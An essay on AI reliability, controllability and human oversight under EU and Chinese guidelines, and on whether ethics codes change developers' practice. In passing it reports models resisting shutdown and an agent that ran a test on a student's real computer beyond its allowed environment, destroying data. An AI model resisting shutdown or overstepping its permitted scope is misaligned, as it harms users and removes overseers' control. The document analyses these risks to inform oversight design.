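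Developers can't easily discover such failures without images from other scanners. Many run stress tests on artificially altered copies of their own images. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found that the usual stress tests consistently underestimated how much a change of scanner would hurt models that read mammograms. A newer method, which generates versions of an image as another scanner might have produced it, predicted the direction of the change in performance for 96% of model and scanner combinations, but still underestimated its size.

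### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose an agent closes a company's monthly accounts in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps right is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. To close the accounts without an error in nine months out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If they cluster in a few difficult months, the agent will complete more than 37% of the accounts without an error. The agent may also detect its own mistakes, and if it immediately corrects half of them, the 37% rises to about 61%.

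Longer tasks are generally harder for agents, but length alone is a poor predictor of success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recorded 23,392 attempts by ten models. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, and every model did worse on the very long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air, the best model on short tasks, dropped from 94.9% to 66.7%, while three others still completed about 80% or more of the very long tasks. On structured data extraction tasks, results barely worsened with length.

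The accounting agent's maker could advertise 99% accuracy even though the customer gets error-free accounts only about one month in three. The European experts didn't specify whether to measure accuracy by steps or by finished tasks, so the agent may satisfy their demand for accuracy. It has more trouble with reproducibility, because if each run has a 37% chance of success, then 46% of the time one of two runs on the same accounts will succeed and the other will fail.

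The agent could even count as a success under the Chinese clause. If last year's version got 98% of steps right, it finished without an error about 13% of the time, so its reliability has nearly tripled. Under the OECD clause, much depends on the effects of the errors and on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

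### Whether agents have become more reliable

Most benchmarks for agents report how often a single attempt succeeds. To measure reliability, researchers repeat each task and compare how many tasks the agent completes at least once with how many it completes every time. The accounting agent would succeed at least once in five attempts about 90% of the time, but it would succeed in all five less than 1% of the time.

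The gap is smaller for real agents, because they find some tasks easy and others impossible, but it is still large. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than when one success was enough. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time.

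In the broadest study of the trend, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They combined twelve measures into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly).

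They concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on the customer service tasks and close to none on the research tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had already solved, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Many coped well when a tool broke but struggled with different wording, such as when a customer asked to "end my plan" instead of cancelling a subscription. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

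Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. Their overall score leaves out safety, reasonably, because an average could hide a rare disaster. It therefore excludes an area of improvement, since the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. An agent that fails every time also gets the maximum score for consistent outcomes. For each task, this measure doubles the success rate, subtracts one and squares the result, so five successes in five attempts score 1, three score 0.04 and none scores 1 again. An agent that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five therefore appears to have become much less consistent, though its user would surely prefer the change.

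Newer models still vary widely from one attempt to the next. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult software engineering, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five attempts for only nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A company that can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus, while one that needs the first attempt to be right would choose Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most within each task, but its overall score was the steadiest because its good and bad attempts cancelled out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between attempts from differences between tasks.

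Agents' reliability, in the sense of getting the same result every time, has probably improved more slowly than their capability. They have improved more at following rules and at matching their stated confidence to how often they succeed. On the research tasks, though, they became no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, which is what users most need to know when deciding what to check.

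### China's guidance on medical imaging

In August 2026 Chinese officials turned the general principles of 2019 into more specific requirements for research on AI that reads medical images. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, written by the medical ethics subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee, cites the 2019 principles and includes "safe and controllable" among its own six. *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (Liu, 2026) reports that Zhang Jun, a Shanghai radiologist, called the document a key step from advocating principles to detailed guidance.

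The section on algorithms in China's ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging asks researchers to test repeatability and state the conditions under which a result can be reproduced. They should also validate a system across different devices, medical institutions and patient groups, and assess how stable its performance is. Ethics committees should check the records of reliability tests and watch for a decline in performance once a system is in use, while doctors keep the final decision. Researchers may not use synthetic data to exaggerate how well a model works, and Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) highlights a general ban on exaggerating performance.

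These tests would probably have exposed the chest X-ray model's failure. The guidance names sensitivity (the share of sick patients a system detects), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). All three depend on the cut-off, so reporting them for a second hospital would have revealed that the model found under 1% of the patients there who had fluid in their lungs. A researcher who reported only how well the model ranked patients could have left that out.

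The subcommittee still set no threshold. Under the guidance, performance should reach a "suitable standard" (*shiyi biaozhun*), with no specified number of hospitals or scanners that would be enough. A team that tested its classifier in Regensburg and reported 50% accuracy would have done the validation, and an ethics committee would then have to decide whether 50% was suitable.

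## What the texts ask for under controllability and human oversight

China's guidance on medical imaging leaves the final decision to a doctor. This protects patients only if the doctor notices when the system is wrong and can overrule it.

Controllability concerns whether anyone can overrule or stop a system. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard that defines AI terms, describes it as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. The external agent can be a program, such as one that cuts off the system when it exceeds a limit. Human oversight, by contrast, is the way people are organized to supervise the system, so it depends on who watches it, what they know, how much time they have, and whether their employer lets them act.

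A controllable system can lack oversight. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, but the operator behind the wheel could have braked at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone.

Staff can also watch a system without knowing how to stop it. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital started using new trading software that its technicians had failed to install on one of eight servers. In 45 minutes the system sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system used fixed rules, not AI, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order describes problems that any automated system could have. Staff received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers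 removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, breaks controllability into parts that engineers can test. The person or program in control has to be able to observe the system's state, and the system has to be able to change state on command, for instance from running to halted. Knight's engineers could change the servers but did not meet the first requirement, because they could not tell which server was at fault. The system also has to behave acceptably while control is being handed over.

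### In the loop, on the loop and in command

"Controllable" is not one of the seven European requirements. The experts covered most of its content under human oversight, which is half of their first requirement, and described three forms of it. Suppose a company uses an office agent to pay its suppliers:

- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision the system makes, so a clerk would approve each payment. The experts thought this was in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".
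- **Human on the loop.** People can intervene while they are designing the system, and they monitor it once it is running. Finance staff would help to set the agent's rules and then watch the list of payments.
- **Human in command.** People oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The finance director could keep the agent away from payments altogether, limit it to small invoices, or make sure that staff can override it.

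Military writers generally use "on the loop" for a supervisor who can step in while a machine is operating. The European definition mentions intervention during design and monitoring during operation, but not intervention during operation. A company that chose only this option could therefore meet the literal definition with finance staff who can watch the agent pay the wrong people and redesign it afterwards, but cannot interrupt a payment. The experts almost certainly did not intend this, and they included the power to override a decision under "in command".

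The experts offered a general rule without saying which form of oversight suits which system. The less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This lets a company give up some control if it has better evidence that the system works. The rule is sensible for a spam filter but harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next.

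The EU guidelines cover other parts of controllability elsewhere. The fallback plan comes under technical robustness, and auditability comes under accountability. The chapter on technical methods suggests that developers build in "white list" rules the system must always follow and "black list" restrictions it must never break, with a separate process to monitor compliance. That separate process is close to the ISO idea of an external agent. The stop button appears only in the assessment list, where developers state whether they have provided a button or procedure to abort an operation safely "where needed", and whether it stops the whole process or only part of it.

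### How the Chinese wording became more specific

In 2019 the Chinese committee asked for steadily improving controllability but attached no right or duty to the word. It added rights in the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, published on 25 September 2021. One of the six basic norms is to ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy. This norm gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time.

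English versions often translate the last of these as a right to "terminate" the system. The Chinese verb, *zhongzhi* (中止), usually means to suspend or break off, while another word with the same pronunciation (终止) means to end for good. An engineer would need to know which the committee meant, because a system that can resume has to keep a record of what it was doing.

Under the Norms, suppliers should also give users a simple way to switch an AI function on or off, and be ready at any time to help others intervene in a system lawfully. On this point the Chinese committee went further than the European experts, who raised the stop button only as a question for developers.

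The standards committee TC260 then addressed the subject in terms of risk, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) included loss of control among the possible future dangers of AI. Version 2.0, from September 2025, has an appendix on trustworthy AI that keeps final decisions with humans, so it makes human control part of trustworthiness, as the EU guidelines do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists kill switches among the framework's technical measures. TC260 also rewrote its safety guidelines to cover each stage of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

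Two documents from May 2026 dealt with newer products. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued opinions on AI agents on 8 May. The opinions call for tools that can "detect, intervene in, block, and recover from" an agent's non-compliant behaviour, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism. Recovery goes beyond the right to halt a system, since someone who stops an agent may still have to undo what it did. The three bodies also support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not list payments as an example.

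According to the World Internet Conference (2026), TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI applications call for human leadership, with mechanisms for control, emergency response and intervention "at key stages". They also ask organisations to keep human judgement and correction in key processes, so that AI does not replace too much human decision-making. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the guidelines, so some of the companies that would have to build these mechanisms into products had a say in the wording. Deciding which stages are "key" is the difficult part. In accounting, it might be every payment, every payment over a certain sum, or the moment someone first gives an agent access to the bank account.

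TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists keeping AI safe and controllable among the framework's guiding ideas. The last of the framework's five principles is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The framework identifies agents that get out of control as a prominent risk and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. In a speech earlier that year, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping listed almost the same measures and urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

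The principle ends with the aim that AI should always remain under human control, in the same Chinese words as the 2021 Norms. In the Norms, the phrase followed a list of people's rights, such as the right to leave an interaction. In the 2026 framework, it follows a list of monitoring and response systems, which governments and large companies are more likely to run than individuals are. This suggests that official concern had moved from whether users can leave an interaction to whether anyone can regain control of AI, though part of the difference may arise because a science ministry's ethics experts wrote the Norms and a cybersecurity committee wrote the framework.

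TC260 also discusses who can change a model's safety mechanisms. In a closed model, the manufacturer designs them alone, outsiders struggle to check them, and users cannot adjust them. In an open-source model, anyone with a copy may weaken or remove them, and nobody can update every copy at once. A stop command from the manufacturer would therefore reach every customer of a closed model but might reach no one who runs an open model on their own machines.

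Framework 3.0 has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents, compared with two pages on trustworthy AI. The framework is not compulsory, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

### An agent that keeps paying

Suppose the company's office agent misreads a file one evening and starts paying last month's invoices again. It makes a transfer every ten seconds, for €1,000 on average. A bookkeeper working late sees the bank balance falling.

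| Text | Who may stop the transfers | How fast | Whether stopping must work by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU guidelines (2019)** | Whoever the company has put in charge of oversight | No time set | Developers answer a question about a stop button or procedure |
| **Chinese principles (2019)** | Nobody in particular | No time set | Controllability improves continuously |
| **Ethical Norms (2021)** | "Humans", with help from the supplier | "At any time" | Implied by the right to halt the system |
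| **Framework 3.0, fifth principle (2026)** | "Human control", with no named person | Emergency response, with no time set | Implied by the aim of constant human control |

The Ethical Norms give the bookkeeper the strongest case for being able to stop the agent. They let her do so "at any time" but don't specify how soon the agent must stop, so a system that halted five minutes after she pressed the button would arguably still comply. The word "humans" is also too broad for an office. If it covered everyone, an intern could halt the payroll, so the company would have to decide who may stop the agent.

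The appendix to Framework 2.0 would help her sooner if "final decision" means the decision to make each payment, because the duplicates would then wait for someone's approval. It would help much less if the phrase means the earlier decision to let the agent make payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, is more definite. It gives payments as an example of an irreversible action for which a company should consider requiring human approval.

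If the bookkeeper needs ten minutes to notice the problem and two more to stop the agent, it will have made 72 transfers, worth €72,000. An instant stop button would prevent only the last 12, so faster detection would help more. A limit of 20 transfers an hour, enforced by the payment software, would hold the loss to €20,000 in the first hour even if the bookkeeper had gone home.

Whether the button works depends on what it is connected to. The model only chooses the agent's actions, and ordinary software carries them out. If the bookkeeper types "stop" into the chat window, her message may become more text for the model to interpret. An administrator can instead shut down the software that runs the agent, though another copy or a scheduled job might continue. Cancelling the agent's access to the bank account blocks new payments whatever the model does. None of these steps recovers money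 that has already left the account, and an instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds.

Framework 3.0 cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown. A company therefore has good reason to put the stop mechanism outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. None of the 2019 or 2021 texts explicitly calls for this, although the separate monitoring process the European experts suggested would be one way to do it.

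Chinese guidance has begun to address control before a company installs an agent. In August, Hong Kong's privacy regulator published a checklist based on a TC260 practice guide from the previous month (PCPD, 2026). Under the checklist, organisations should choose agents with built-in safety protections, reject those with clearly unreasonable security risks, and deploy them in a suitable way. Under Framework 3.0, companies should build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). A supplier would find it hard to justify selling a payment agent with no reliable way to stop it under that standard.

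Technical experts at a Chinese computing conference in autumn 2026 also emphasized limiting what AI may do more than being able to stop it. China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports a proposal to let AI use tools and resources but not extend its own permissions or acquire more resources by itself. Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told the conference about a student who asked an agent to carry out a security test in an isolated environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead, and all the data there was lost, so a right to halt the agent would have helped little by the time the student noticed.

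Limits on agents are also difficult to set. Wei Tao, the chief technology security officer of the payments company Ant Group, pointed out that people direct agents in ordinary language, which is too ambiguous to set an exact limit. An instruction to "pay the outstanding invoices" could easily include a disputed one. A cap on the number of transfers is exact, but it applies equally to correct and mistaken payments.

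### Whether human overseers catch errors and bias

A company could try to avoid the problem by having a clerk approve each payment, but that works only if the clerk spots the wrong ones. Researchers have mostly studied how well people spot such errors when they receive an AI system's recommendation and then decide themselves.

One of the largest experiments, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender,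 but participants' own prejudices still influenced those choices.

In the interviews and workshops that followed, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Even a well-meaning recruiter would struggle to spot bias in a single recommendation, as the paired loan applications showed.

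An American experiment shows more clearly that biased advice can change what people do. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. The candidates' names and memberships suggested their race. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no group, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time, so their oversight gave the other candidates little protection.

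Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but even experts often do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could see the scan, so they could in principle have ignored the suggestion.

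People did better in a real workplace. Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had usually heard details from the caller and could look up other records, so they had something to check the score against.

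*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human oversight may therefore become less effective as systems improve, at least for catching ordinary errors. Overseers can still be valuable for preventing rare disasters or raising objections unrelated to accuracy, which these experiments did not measure.

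Most of this research concerns single recommendations, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions in a row. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people supervise agents in daily work. New users of its programming agent, Claude Code, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In military terms, they seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on it, which isn't necessarily careless. This kind of supervision suits programming better than payments, because a user can usually undo a programming mistake.

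In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2022) draws a stricter conclusion from the earlier research. Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they make faulty systems look legitimate, because they rely on people to do something that people generally can't do. Green would require a public body to produce evidence that its overseers can do the job before it uses an algorithm. A company could easily gather such evidence about the payments clerk by adding duplicate invoices to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects. The European experts came closest to this in the final assessment list of 2020, which includes a question about whether overseers have had specific training, but not about whether they catch mistakes.

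## Whether guidelines change what developers do

Explanations, reliability tests and stop buttons exist only if someone builds them. The EU guidelines and the Chinese principles carry no penalties, so they have to work by persuading the people who make AI systems. The argument that they can do so has four premises:

1. Developers know the guidelines.
2. The text settles real design choices.
3. Developers have the time and authority to act on it.
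4. Their employers reward them for acting on it, or at least don't punish them.

If all four are true, guidelines should change what developers build. If any is false, developers are unlikely to follow guidelines voluntarily, though the guidelines may still have an effect in other ways, for example if a company or legislature makes them compulsory.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The best-known test of a written code predates both documents. In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional association in computing, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

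Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. All participants then considered the same 11 dilemmas, seven of which came from questions programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions when it detected an official inspection. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

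The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who had hardly looked at the code.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) concludes from this that the effectiveness of ethical codes "is almost zero", a much stronger claim than the experiment supports. On a question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one answer, compared with 50% of those who had not. With 11 questions, a gap that large can easily arise by chance, but an experiment with such a small sample could also miss a real effect. Other questions left little room for improvement. On one, 32 of the 34 students who hadn't seen the code chose to stay late instead of copying the data.

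The ACM code is also very general, since it applies to all computing work, and participants saw it only briefly. The comparison group had just heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code's wording adds to a plain appeal to ethics. It recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies in other fields. Six found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two found no significant effect.

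The experiment is still useful for testing the four premises. Participants had the code in front of them, and because the company was imaginary, they had plenty of authority and risked nothing, so only the second premise was seriously in doubt. If the code really had no effect, the most likely reason is that its wording didn't settle the dilemmas, or that it recommended what participants would have done anyway.

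A real scandal may influence developers more than a code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal afterwards, and none had been willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so those who did may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

### What companies were doing

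*The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020), published a year after the EU guidelines, surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, most of them in Finland or the United States. Of these companies, 48% had a fallback plan for irregularities, which the European experts had asked for as part of robustness. Just over half thought nobody could misuse their system, although 34% had already had trouble with unexpected behaviour. Among those who answered a question about documentation, 26% reported having little or none.

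The researchers concluded that AI ethics guidelines had had no notable impact, noting that the 106 companies that developed AI gave much the same answers as those that didn't. This similarity is some evidence for their conclusion, but it doesn't prove that developers had ignored the guidelines, because fallback plans and good records are part of any careful software project. Nobody had surveyed the same companies before 2019, so their answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

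*How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022), a later study, tested the EU guidelines more directly by comparing the practices of 39 companies that worked with AI against the seven European requirements. It found a notable gap. The companies did not address fairness or societal and environmental well-being, which the researchers describe as new to software development. Companies seem to have done better on requirements that resembled what software engineers already did. If so, even meeting a requirement is weak evidence that the guidelines changed anything.

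### Hearing of a principle and understanding it

Developers have become much more familiar with these ideas since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Later studies describe widespread awareness, specialist jobs and routine tests for fairness.

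Part of this trend may come from the choice of interviewees, because companies now have more specialists for researchers to talk to. One study in the review avoids that problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

Guidelines account for only some of this awareness. Developers in Europe often said they had learned about these subjects, especially privacy, from a law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Those in the United States and Britain more often mentioned company policies and public debate. The best evidence for the first premise comes from Australia, where developers traced their awareness to the government's voluntary AI ethics principles.

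*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024. About three quarters had experience developing AI. The best predictor of whether someone knew AI ethics principles was familiarity with government initiatives, above all the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force that August. The law may have led people to the principles, but the survey can't show this, because people who read about one probably also read about the other, and people who exaggerate their knowledge probably exaggerate both.

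Developers may also know a principle without being able to apply it. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise or training. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex from their data, although a model can often infer a person's sex from other details. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

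### Two kinds of fairness

Choosing among fairness measures is hard even for someone who understands them, because they can conflict. Suppose the bank's engineer tests a loan model on 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those 100 people. It is fair by a measure called equal opportunity, because every man and woman who would repay gets a loan. But women get loans only two thirds as often as men, so the model looks unfair by a measure based on approval rates. To approve 50 of each, the bank would have to refuse ten men who would repay and lend to ten women who would not.

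Neither the EU guidelines nor the Chinese principles specify a measure, so an engineer could read both and still not know which model to build.

A similar complaint about guidelines, company policies or tools appears in more than 100 of the papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), based on interviews at Australia's national science agency, adds that the principles appear to focus more on users and affected people than on developers. The second premise is therefore false for many of the choices developers face.

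More specific advice might solve this problem, and Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested it in a randomised experiment. About 400 machine learning engineers wrote programs to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details in a job application. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers divided them into four groups:

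- One group received training data that represented the whole population.
- Another received data with realistic gaps, of the kind that arises when an employer knows the performance only of people it has hired.
- A third received the same flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a short paper in plain language on how to correct for such gaps.

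The researchers then ran each program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. The flawed data caused most of the bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by reducing random error, but did little about bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most engineers who received the paper didn't follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

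This is stronger evidence than answers to imaginary dilemmas, because it concerns programs that people actually wrote. It gives some support to the idea that specific guidance can work. But the engineers who understood the paper may have been better at the task anyway, and a guideline that most readers can't use will not change much. The evidence also suggests that a company could do more about bias by paying for better data than by circulating advice, and engineers seldom make that decision.

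### Time, authority and rewards

More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often have to test for bias on a product team's schedule, so they check only superficially. Startups have even less time and money for this work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

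Developers who notice a problem may have nobody suitable to ask. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* draws on interviews with 40 developers. In a summary of this and similar research, Baldwin and colleagues write that most developers know about the ethical issues but lack formal training and support, and often rely on informal advice from co-workers.

A study from September 2026 suggests that the problem has persisted. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research easily named risks in their own systems and safeguards they wanted to add. They felt unable to add these safeguards because of deadlines, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed. The lead researcher, Alessia Vlasceanu, said they worked in organisations where raising concerns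 "costs you professionally". Interviews can't establish how common this is, and the researchers plan a larger survey. If it is common, more training for engineers would do little good.

Some decisions are outside any developer's control. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* makes this argument about researchers whose civilian work ends up in military or surveillance systems. They may fully understand the danger but have no say in how others use their results.

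Evidence also suggests that employers reward some of this work. Deng and colleagues found studies in which good documentation had become part of employees' performance targets, and others in which managers began to support work on explainability once customers asked for it. Regulation was also an effective argument inside companies. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already reported that developers saw ethics as important in principle but remote from their current work, while regulation forced them to consider it. In a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers from 20 countries, *AI Ethics* (2022) found that the lack of legal frameworks and monitoring bodies was among the most common obstacles.

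The job market seems to have moved in the same direction. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that ethicists, algorithmic auditors and similar specialists held 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 but only 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew rapidly. Their share could have fallen without the number of jobs falling, but Donig believes that the field has largely disappeared. This partly conflicts with Deng and colleagues, who describe a growing number of dedicated roles. Both accounts could be right if companies have replaced people who asked whether to build a system with people who check that it meets the rules. The fourth premise would then hold for whatever the law requires, but not for much of the rest.

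### When developers have to use a method

Some studies found that ethical guidance changed how developers worked, usually when someone required or organised its use. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020), developers had to use an ethical decision method called RESOLVEDD and keep track of their decisions. Their design process became more transparent, and they took more responsibility for the results. But the method did not make them want to keep using it, and their commitment ended when the outside pressure stopped.

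Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study that found data scientists and product managers adapting fairness checklists to their own tools and routines. Earlier research had seldom found such checklists in daily use. In another study they describe, practitioners said that a Google guidebook had alerted them to risks to customers that they had overlooked. Such checklists and guidebooks relate much more directly to a developer's work than a principle such as "AI systems should be fair".

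Only two of the 161 studies in the review were controlled experiments, and 106 used interviews. Most of what researchers know about the effects of guidelines therefore comes from what practitioners told them. People who volunteer to discuss responsible AI are unlikely to be typical, and they may overstate their own good intentions and the obstacles their employers create.

### Developers in China

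There is much less evidence about Chinese developers. Only nine of the 161 studies included any participants from Asia. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 16 of the 411 people who gave a location were in Asia. The researchers wrote the survey in English and recruited partly through Reddit and X, which China blocks.

The most relevant study in the review by Deng and colleagues is a 2023 comparison of Chinese and American practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequalities, while the Chinese were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to reduce regional income differences. Deng and colleagues interpret this as low awareness of responsible AI. That seems unfair, because the third Chinese principle also aims to narrow regional gaps. A developer in Chengdu who hopes AI will help poorer provinces shares that aim, whether or not she has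 read the document. The reviewers have a better case on privacy, because the fourth Chinese principle covers it. They link low concern about privacy to public acceptance of state surveillance.

The German research institute MERICS (2023) found a large gap between broad principles and practice in many countries, and considered it especially large in China because the Communist Party relies on AI to achieve its vision of government. MERICS assessed policy and did not survey developers, and China has issued many more detailed standards and rules since.

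Chinese researchers have begun to study the question. In *Development, Reliability, and Structural Validity of the Scale*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues developed a questionnaire on AI researchers' knowledge, attitudes and practice in ethics. Such a survey could show whether Chinese developers fail to act on principles because they don't know them or for some other reason. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, Junhua Zhu, who also reviewed the Chinese articles on AI ethics, has interviewed algorithm designers in China about fairness. Zhu's reason was that the norms and routines behind Chinese AI development remain poorly understood in the West.

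### The comparison with medicine

Many sets of AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Three of the four European principles have close counterparts among them. Since doctors have worked with such principles for decades, AI developers might be able to do the same. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this hope overlooks four differences between the fields:

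1. **Common aims and duties.** A doctor has a fiduciary duty to patients, meaning a duty to put their interests first. A developer at a bank works for the bank, and the loan applicants are not her patients.
2. **Professional history and norms.** Medicine has a long tradition of describing what a good doctor does. AI development is young, and people enter it from many fields.
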